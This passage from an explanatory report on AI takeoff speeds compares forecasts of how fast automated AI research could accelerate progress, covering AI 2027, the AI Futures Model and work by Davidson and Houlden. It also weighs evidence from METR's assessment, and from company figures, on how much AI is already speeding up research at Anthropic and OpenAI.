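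Kokotajlo and Lifland expected much faster growth when they wrote the forecast for AI 2027. For each step between two milestones, they estimated how many years a fixed human staff with a fixed supply of chips would need. They then estimated how quickly AI systems would do the same work, with the speed-up rising as the work progressed.

| Step | Years for humans alone | Speed-up from AI | Median time with AI |
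|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (15% chance of 0) | 5× rising to 25× | 0.3 years |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25× rising to 250× | 0.3 years |
| To superintelligence in every field | 95 | 250× rising to 2,000× | 0.16 years |

On a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best human researcher is above the median researcher at an AI company. A superintelligence has a similar margin over the best humans at every cognitive task.

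To get the 19 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that people have done ten years' worth of research by the time AI matches the median researcher, and that another five would bring it to the level of the best. Those five years raise total research effort by half, from 10 to 15 years' worth. The next gap is twice as large, so effort has to rise by half twice more, from 15 to about 34, which adds 19 years' worth of research. If the speed-up rises smoothly from 25 to 250, AI systems do that research in less than four months.

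These assumptions imply very high returns to research. A 50% increase in effort makes AI research five times as fast, which Kokotajlo and Lifland equate to an r of about 4, compared with Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2. They attribute the difference to the greater weight they give to jumps in the quality of AI research. With returns this high, each doubling of the speed-up takes only about 70% as long as the one before.

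A human-only year represents less progress than a year in Davidson and Houlden's results. Staff and chips increase during an ordinary year of AI progress, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's imagined humans get no more of either and face increasingly hard problems. The steps add up to 118 human-only years, which Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate to be equivalent to ten years of ordinary progress. The forecast fits those ten years into about 13 months, so effective compute grows about two-billionfold a year. Davidson and Houlden put that growth rate among roughly the fastest 20% of outcomes in their own model.

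Kokotajlo and Lifland were very uncertain. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. Their estimate of how long the last step would take humans alone ranged from 2.4 years to a million years. Forecasters from FutureSearch expected the first two steps to take longer than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, with medians of 0.55 years and one year.

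### Why the AI Futures Model is slower

The successor to that forecast gives slower growth in its typical case, mainly because AI research taste improves more slowly. In the December 2025 version, the AI Futures Project estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various measures. With median inputs and better taste as the only driver of progress, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in AI 2027.

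The model still produces fast outcomes, because the number of chips keeps growing and better coding also helps. With Lifland's inputs, it produced a 26% chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of an "automated coder", an AI system that can replace a company's entire coding staff, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's effect on designing and making chips and on the wider economy.

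The AI Futures Project revised the model in 2026 to simulate the leading AI's training run, because software improvements have no effect until a company trains an AI with them. This slowed growth somewhat and made very fast outcomes less likely. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, allowing for retraining made almost no difference, so its effect seems to depend on how freely a company can shorten its training runs. One AI Futures Project forecaster suspects that the model omits other delays, and set a minimum of six months for the first part of the takeoff in a quarter of simulations.

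In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence and an 80th percentile of about ten. His median dates for the two milestones, 2032 and 2036, are four years apart. The gap is longer than two years because long delays are possible at every stage, and they push the median date for superintelligence later by more than the typical length of the step.

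Both figures can be roughly converted into growth rates. If the distance is about ten years of ordinary progress, as Davidson and Houlden estimated for AI 2027, crossing it in two years requires effective compute to grow 100,000-fold a year. Crossing it in ten years requires tenfold growth a year, the same as now. Lifland therefore gives about a one-in-five chance that progress after the automation of coding averages no more than today's pace. Even maintaining today's pace could require a lot of help from AI, because he expects growth in compute to slow considerably in the 2030s.

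All the project's latest forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically possible. The project also judged that AI progress since the publication of AI 2027 had run at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. That is evidence about the approach to full automation but doesn't test the forecast of what happens afterwards.

In most simulations of METR's simpler timelines model, which has eight parameters instead of 33, AI efficiency rises between 1,000-fold and 10-million-fold by 2035, and research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold. The efficiency gains average 2.2- to 6-fold a year over the nine years from early 2026. Growth would probably be faster towards the end, when AI does nearly all the research, but reaching these totals doesn't require a year of 1,000-fold growth.

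### What a capped pace would allow

In the earlier example, a fixed supply of experiment compute capped research at 32 times the old pace, which still allows a large jump in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose efficiency had been tripling every year, and research then ran at 30 times the old pace. In one year, efficiency would grow by a factor of 3³⁰, or about 14 orders of magnitude. It would reach Davidson and Houlden's lowest ceiling in five months and their highest in just over 13 months.

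That calculation is too generous, because it assumes that improvements never get harder to find. With Davidson and Houlden's median value for the increase in difficulty, β = 0.25, each doubling of training efficiency reduces its growth rate by about 30%. More labour can't make up for this once research is at its cap. After t years, efficiency would have grown by a factor of

(1 + ½ × 30 × ln 3 × t)² ≈ (1 + 16.5t)².

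This gives about 300-fold growth in the first year and less than fourfold in the second. The company would also take time to get near the cap. The formula that produced the cap of 32 implies that 900 times the labour makes research only about ten times as fast. If research stayed at that pace, the first year would bring about 40-fold growth.

A cap therefore allows about one and a half to two and a half years of ordinary progress in the first year, after which growth soon returns to roughly its old rate. Sceptics who defend a cap of around 30 must still expect that jump, unless they also think the initial speed-up would be small or the ceiling is close. But software would remain far below a ceiling six orders of magnitude away.

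### The forecasts compared

Every figure in the growth column measures effective compute, not the number of AI researchers. Most are converted from years of progress, counting each year as a tenfold increase, and are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. When the stock of chips is fixed, all of the growth comes from software.

| Assumption | Annual growth in effective compute | How long it lasts | What stops it |
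|---|---|---|---|
| Present trends, with no further speed-up from AI | 10×, about 3× of it from software | Perhaps six or seven years for the largest training runs | Limits on spending and electric power |
| METR's simpler model | 2.2× to 6× on average, from software alone | About nine years, to 2035 | The forecast ends there |
| Research at 10 to 30 times the old pace, with improvements getting harder to find | 40× to 300× in the first year | About a year | Rising difficulty with no further gain from labour |
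| Research at 30 times the old pace, with no rise in difficulty | 10¹⁴× | 5 to 13 months | The software ceiling |
| Davidson and Houlden, median inputs | 25,000× in the first year | Doublings shorten for about five months, then lengthen | Falling returns as software nears its ceiling |
| Davidson and Houlden, 57% chance | At least 1,000× | One year | Falling returns, then the ceiling |
| Davidson and Houlden, 18% chance | At least 10 billion× | One year | The ceiling, at most 16 orders of magnitude away |
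| Greenblatt's median | 1 million× | The first year | The estimate covers only that year |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | About 2 billion× | About 13 months | The forecast ends at superintelligence |
| Lifland's median in 2026, with growing chips | About 100,000× | Two years | The forecast ends at superintelligence |

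## What changes when the supply of chips grows too

A company that automated its AI research would keep buying chips. The world's stock of AI chips already grows about threefold a year. AI could speed this up by earning money to buy more chips, designing better ones and, with the help of robots, building more chip factories. These steps take longer than improving software, so they would add little to the first months of a software-driven acceleration, but they could determine how far progress goes after that.

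### Ordinary chip growth during a software acceleration

Suppose a company has 30,000 AI researchers on the day of full automation, and its stock of chips triples every year. At r = 1.2, its software would improve a thousandfold in 98 days even without more chips. In that time, its stock of chips grows by 34%. The company can then run about 10,000 more copies of the original model and a third more experiments, which makes research about 19% faster, a small gain compared with the gain from software.

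Chip growth matters much more if research runs into the compute limit. In the earlier example of research capped at 30 times its old pace, the pace could rise only with experiment compute. If experiment compute triples in a year, research becomes 3^0.6 ≈ 1.9 times as fast under the usual parallel penalty, and the cap rises from 30 to 58. If improvements get harder to find at the same rate as in that example, algorithmic efficiency after t years has grown by a factor of

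[1 + 25 × (3^(0.6t) − 1)]².

The last column of the table multiplies this by the growth in the chips themselves.

| Year after research reaches the cap | Algorithmic efficiency, fixed chips | Algorithmic efficiency, chips tripling | Effective compute, chips tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300× | 590× | 1,800× |
| Second | 3.8× | 8.1× | 24× |
| Third | 2.2× | 5.1× | 15× |
| Long run | Almost no growth | 3.7× | 11× |

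Tripling the chips only doubles the first year's gain in efficiency, but it keeps progress going in later years. Effective compute eventually grows about elevenfold a year, close to today's rate. Ordinary chip growth therefore eases the compute limit but doesn't remove it. In this case, progress would keep accelerating only if growth in the chip supply also sped up.

### Using revenue to buy more chips

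Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which make better AI. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, this loop can work within a single company long before AI noticeably affects the whole economy, and it is already doing so. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and faster at some companies, such as Anthropic. But investors still fund most of these companies' spending, paying for chips because they expect future revenue. This lets a company expand before its customers have paid for it, but a loss of investor confidence could interrupt the loop.

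A company with enough money can rent existing chips within weeks or months, but only by outbidding whoever was using them. New capacity depends on chip factories, data centres and power connections, which can take years to build.

### Designing better chips

AI could also do the research now done by engineers at chip designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips. Forethought estimates the returns to this research in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* The estimate starts from an r of about 5 for all inputs to hardware research. If human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, r for thinking alone is about 3. Forethought doubles this because better chips also allow a company to train more capable models, then lowers it to about 4 because the easiest improvements will already have been made.

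The doubling uses much the same uncertain exchange rate as the software estimate. Without the doubling, r would be about 2, still well above the threshold. Even so, Forethought gives only a 65% chance that chip design alone could sustain acceleration, partly because experts think current chip technology is approaching physical limits.

The delay comes from manufacturing. A better algorithm can improve the work of every chip a company already owns, while a better chip design has to go through testing and months of production, and improves only the chips made from then on. Suppose a year's production of chips with the old design would raise total computing power 2.6-fold. If AI doubles the performance of new chips, the same number of them would raise it 4.2-fold. That is only 62% more, because the original chips are still part of the total.

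In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software doubling times stop getting shorter after about five months. The first chips designed during the acceleration might not have left the factory by then.

### Building more chip factories

If robots could do all the physical work of making chips, including building factories and more robots, the chip supply could grow without more human workers. Twice as many robots could build twice as many new robots, so r would be about 1 even if the robots never improved. Improvements in the robots would raise r, and scarce raw materials would lower it, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. Forethought estimates about an 80% chance that this loop could sustain acceleration by itself.

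*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If the economy reinvested everything it could, physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half, output would double every 20 months. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on the same question, also estimates that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year.

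These rates apply to an economy that already has the robots. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double at first, and electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production now doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. A shortage of high-precision gears limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output.

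*The industrial explosion* argues that human workers following instructions from AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots replaced them. Even that would be slow compared with software that doubles every few weeks.

### From Davidson's 2023 model to a general condition

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) was an early attempt to model these loops together. It built on *Bio Anchors*, a forecast that treated progress in algorithms and chips as steady trends. In Davidson's model, progress in both depends on research spending, and AI does a growing share of the research before it can do all of it.

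Davidson's median assumption was that training an AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020. An AI able to do a fifth of those tasks, weighted by economic value, would need 10,000 times fewer. Davidson gave a 50% chance that going from a fifth of the tasks to all of them would take less than three years, and a 25% chance of less than one. With a median requirement of 10³¹ operations instead, the chance that it would take less than a year rose to 40%.

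The gap between those two requirements still matters. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, estimates that the largest training systems of 2028 could support runs of 5 × 10²⁸ operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year from 2020, such a run would match one of about 3 × 10³² operations using 2020 algorithms. That is well above the lower requirement but about 3,000 times smaller than the higher one.

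Later work replaced most of the model's estimates. Davidson and Houlden re-estimated the returns to software research and the initial speed-up, and a 2026 working paper replaced the simulation of linked technologies with a general condition for acceleration. Forethought still uses the 2023 estimate for hardware, an r of 5, as its starting value.

The working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats the economy as a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding improvements.

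Cunningham and colleagues state the condition using a feedback matrix, a table showing how much faster each technology or stock of equipment improves when another one rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. Suppose every technology improves by a few per cent, in proportions chosen so that the pace of improvement in each rises by the same multiple of its own percentage gain. The largest such multiple is the dominant eigenvalue. If it is above 1, each technology's pace of improvement rises by a larger percentage than its level, so its percentage growth rate rises.

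### An example with software and chips

Let S be the quality of software and H the quality of the installed chips. AI labour is proportional to S × H, because an improvement in either lets the company run more researchers. The example ignores manufacturing delays and the extra experiments that better chips allow.

Suppose research in each sector speeds up with labour to the power 0.3, as before, and improvements get harder to find at the rate β = 0.5. Each sector then has r = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, too low to accelerate alone. The laws of motion are

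dS/dt ∝ S^0.8 × H^0.3 and dH/dt ∝ S^0.3 × H^0.8.

The exponent 0.8 is 1 + 0.3 − 0.5, and the exponents make up the feedback matrix.

| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software improvement | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| Pace of chip improvement | +0.3% | +0.8% |

If chips stay the same, a 1% improvement in software raises the pace of software improvement by only 0.8%. The percentage growth rate therefore falls, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. The same happens to chips if software stays the same. But if both improve by 1%, the pace in each sector rises by 1.1%, with 0.8% coming from its own improvement and 0.3% from the other's. The dominant eigenvalue is then 1.1, and each doubling takes 7% less time than the last.

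Forethought's shortcut of adding the values of r gives the same answer. Here 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so growth accelerates. On this basis, Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip design together, and about 90% when robots also build the factories. However, the values of r are correlated. For example, if extra intelligence helps little with research, all the loops are weaker.

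Neither test shows how soon the acceleration would matter. In the example, infinitely many doublings would fit into about seven and a half years if the first took six months, but into about 45 years if it took three years. Adding a strong but slow hardware loop can therefore make eventual acceleration much more likely without changing the first year's forecast much.

### How much automation would be enough

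Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors applied their condition to estimates of research productivity in several sectors. In a plain-language summary, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they report that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating a task in producing final goods, because returns have diminished less in hardware.

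In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity (infinite output) within six years. Both this result and the 13% threshold rely on the Cobb-Douglas form, under which tasks that only people can do never set a hard limit. With stronger bottlenecks, growth trails off, though Davidson and colleagues show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this. They also warn that an economy just past the 13% threshold might take many decades to reach very fast growth.

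The economic loops are also hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues count five more elasticities that the full condition requires, including how much a gain in capability raises economic output, for which little direct evidence exists.

### Whether investment can keep growing

The chip supply could also start growing more slowly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frontier training runs cost about $500 million in compute, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue disappoints, companies may cut back sharply. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a discussion of long-run trends, one speaker expected the fivefold annual growth in training compute to slow within about two years and thought the slowdown had probably already begun.

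*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that if funding stopped rising, computing power would grow only about 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which chips improve for a given price, compared with 3.55-fold when the paper was written. The roughly 2,000-fold growth expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years to repeat. In the compute-limited example above, effective compute would end up growing about 2.1-fold a year instead of elevenfold.

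*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. The paper assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, which rules out acceleration from software alone. Under this assumption, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. OpenAI projects that its compute will grow at close to the past rate until about 2028 and then slow. On that projection, AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

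As a partial check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute on a logarithmic scale, but showed signs of levelling off for the largest models. This supports the assumed link between the two, but doesn't test whether AI researchers could make up for scarce experiments.

The deeper objection is that investment in AI can't outgrow the economy for long. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that a single training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030 if spending stayed on trend. Cunningham and colleagues write that AI research could eventually "run out of GDP". Genewein and colleagues add that the point at which scaling stops paying off depends on how much money AI earns, which is hard to predict.

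The economic loop could raise this limit by making the economy grow faster. If output doubled every year, as in Binder's estimate, while AI's share of the economy stayed constant and chip performance per dollar kept improving 1.4-fold a year, the chip supply would grow about 2.8-fold a year, slightly less than it does now. Even an industrial explosion might therefore only keep the chip supply growing at about its present rate, unless AI also sped up chip design or took a larger share of output.

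Electricity may become scarce before money does. The power that leading AI supercomputers require has been doubling every year, while Binder expects total generation to take four years to double even in a boom. Data centres can grow faster than the grid for a time by taking a larger share of its power, but they then compete with other users for it. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI. Binder argues that if one state or country forbids construction, developers will build in another that allows it.

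## What the AI companies' own figures show so far

Most of the growth models begin at full automation, but AI systems were already speeding up AI research well before then. By October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before late 2025, and AI assistance was probably the main reason. It is much harder to tell whether this feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. Nearly all the relevant figures come from the companies and measure different things, including test scores, lines of code and how productive employees feel.

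### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a news site's summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

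The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch AI Capabilities Index. Like the public index, it uses many models' scores on many tests to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so a point on it may not equal a point on the public index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025.

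The 95% interval for that figure, 1.5 to 2.8, understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. Different assumptions about how test difficulty is distributed give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. The best models are also running out of test questions they can't answer, which makes further gains hard to measure. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

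METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They were less sure how far this applies to open-ended work, where success is harder to score.

The estimate rose with newer models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 in documents that Anthropic published with earlier models. Scores from the newer unreleased models make it less plausible that progress jumped only once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate, though someone who looked only at public models could argue this. The speed-up also surprised some forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt, whose trade-off between copies and ability appeared earlier,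 had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a reasonable commercial motive and arguably a safety motive too. But the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the conclusion. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

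Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict of interest had reviewed that person's work.

An earlier disclosure shows how much wording can matter. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but still below twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

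The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), crossing it requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with the automation of research as a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

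### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and would by itself have made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. It is less confident about late 2025, when the acceleration began, and thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part then. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the company's staff had no agreed view.

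Training methods could be another factor. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, that OpenAI's progress on the public index also became about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic showed no such change until late 2025, so its acceleration might be the same one-off gain from the same kind of training, a year later.

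Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first part of this argument, since it finds a clear acceleration in several measures around the release of reasoning models in 2024. The timing is also a problem for the view that AI assistance is the main cause. The company OpenAI has strong coding agents too, but nostalgebraist sees only one change of pace in OpenAI's record. However, METR had access to Anthropic's data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it was better placed to separate the causes than anyone working from public scores. Future data should help to separate them, because a new training method would raise the rate of progress once, while a strengthening feedback loop would keep raising it, and should eventually do so at every company that uses capable agents.

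Research compute may deserve some of the credit as well. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also give its researchers more compute for testing ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this, because researchers who produce more ideas need more experiments. One of Greenblatt's models makes software progress proportional to

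(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labour and research compute both triple, progress triples, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. The argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, and a figure for how fast the company's research compute actually grew would make it much stronger. If Anthropic bought extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was also indirectly responsible for the acceleration that came from that compute.

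### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' output by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the increase in three steps.

1. Overall progress combines better software with more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress would need to be three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
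2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in the research function used earlier, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in software progress, or 4- to 9-fold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the increase in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that it had reached about tenfold by late 2026.

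Tenfold here means that each researcher works ten times as fast, which would help more than having a team of ten.

In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that they voted with emoji reactions and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The match with Cotra's tenfold figure adds little support, since her figure could easily be several times too high or too low.

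Tadepalli's objection affects this estimate too. If software progress is three times as fast and research compute has stayed on its old path, Greenblatt's formula implies that labour has risen by a factor of 3^(1/0.55), or about 7.4. If research compute has also tripled relative to that path, labour only has to have tripled. Without knowing how much compute Anthropic's researchers have for experiments, outsiders can't tell whether the company's AI systems have made those researchers three times or ten times as productive.

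### What lines of code measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers added eight times as much code per person per day to its shared codebase as they had before coding agents, a baseline that Cunningham and colleagues date to 2024. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality, but the company says it doesn't reward people for writing more code.

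Coding is only part of research, so eight times the code can't mean eight times the research. A July 2026 note by METR estimates the increase in a researcher's total output by assuming that coding used to take half of each researcher's time:

8^0.5 = 2.8.

This calculation uses the Cobb-Douglas form, but the result changes little if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. Total output rises 2.7-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and 2.9-fold with an elasticity of 2. The share of time spent on coding matters more. If coding took 30% of the time, total output has risen only 1.9-fold.

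The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. AI-written code may be longer than necessary, and some of it may be poor. METR's *Notes* summarises a study of recent agents' solutions to a standard set of programming tasks. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. Anthropic's figure counts only code that the company accepted, which excludes some bad code but not unnecessary code. If half of the additional code were unnecessary, useful code would have risen about fourfold and total output would only have doubled.

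Even good code can be less valuable than the code written before it. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. This is a gain, but people probably skipped the experiments they thought least promising. Running those as well may double the number of experiments without doubling discoveries.

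However, the code figure leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning experiments or interpreting results. METR's estimate of 2.8 covers only coding agents and is well below the tenfold that Cotra infers. The gap suggests that AI is helping a great deal with other work, that research compute has grown faster than before, or that the tenfold estimate is too high.

### Asking people how much faster they work

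Self-reports can cover a researcher's whole job, but people are bad at judging what they would have achieved without AI.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with sixteen experienced open-source developers working on software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools for each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Current tools are far better, so the slowdown itself is out of date, but the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

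METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers newer data, in which later AI tools do seem to make software developers faster. But the trial has become difficult to repeat because many developers no longer want to do half of their tasks without AI. Those who refuse are probably the ones who benefit most, so a trial without them is likely to underestimate the gain.

A survey can reach people who would never join such a trial. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, technical workers estimated both how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced. The two can differ because someone might finish a minor task ten times as fast and gain little from it. Cunningham and colleagues give a range of 1.4 to 2 for the reported productivity gains. METR calls surveys useful but flawed, mainly because people find it hard to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

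Anthropic's staff reported a productivity gain of about fourfold when the company released Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks the company to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. It also asks what Anthropic's leaders believe about a more precisely defined quantity, such as how much AI speeds up each researcher's labour. A fourfold gain could mean finishing certain tasks in a quarter of the time, writing four times as much code or doing four times as much useful research, and each would affect the pace of progress differently.

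METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on such a survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR's May 2026 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The survey's problems included the number of respondents and the coarseness and framing of the questions. The report also depended heavily on evidence that the public couldn't see, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. More seriously, its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. If METR's November estimate is right, this speed-up had already begun.

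### What growing use of AI shows

Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference, which means running models to write code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure measures the compute used for AI labour, so it avoids the problem of self-reports.

OpenAI's statement gives only the hundredfold ratio. The share must have been 1% or less at the start, since it can't exceed 100%. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, in which case almost all research compute would still go to other uses, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would be an enormous change in how the company does research. The figure also measures compute used rather than research produced. A hundred times as much coding inference could include many failed attempts, and the hundredth agent working on a problem may contribute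 very little.

The figure shows that a company can expand its AI workforce much faster than its stock of chips by taking compute from other research. This can't continue for long, because six more months at the same rate would take the AI workforce's share of compute from 1% to 100%, leaving nothing for experiments.

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI does. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of this data by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Growth in AI's share of the work may slow near full automation, because the remaining tasks tend to be the hardest for AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

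### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues used these kinds of figures to test their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which multiplies three links and asks whether the product is above 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so the return to research is

ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

A gain of one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 15% more efficiency, because capability responds to efficiency with an elasticity of 6.5 (1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.154). With a return to research of 1, keeping up the pace after that gain takes about 15% more research effort. If the more capable model supplies all of this extra effort, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. Otherwise, people and chips have to provide the rest.

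To estimate what the models actually supply, they use the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. Capability had risen by about 16 points since the launch of coding agents, so each point added about

ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087,

or 9%. This is a little over half of the required 15%, and the product of the three links is 0.56. They conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but they also see evidence that the gain per point has been increasing.

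This conclusion depends heavily on a few uncertain inputs, and the table shows how the result changes when they vary. A loop strength above 1 means acceleration sustains itself.

| Assumptions | Effort needed per point | Effort gained per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% | 0.47 |
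| Productivity gain of 2 | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Gain of 4, with labour as half of research effort | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Gain of 12 over 16 points | 15% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Gain of 12 over 24 points | 15% | 10% | 0.67 |

The tenfold rate in the second row is Anson Ho's best guess. If it is right and research effort only tripled each year, the threshold falls to 7% and the loop already sustains itself. But Ho's range is so wide that changing this input alone can move the result from well below the threshold to far above it.

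The fifth row corrects an apparent overestimate. The condition concerns total research effort, which includes experiments, whereas survey respondents reported on their own productivity. If labour and experiments matter equally, making people four times as productive only doubles total research effort. The loop is then at 0.28, or 0.59 with Ho's tenfold rate.

The newer evidence from Anthropic doesn't settle the matter. A 12-fold gain would just reach the threshold if it came from a rise of 16 points, but the rise was probably larger, because models have improved since the survey that gave the fourfold figure. The 24 points in the last row are only an illustration.

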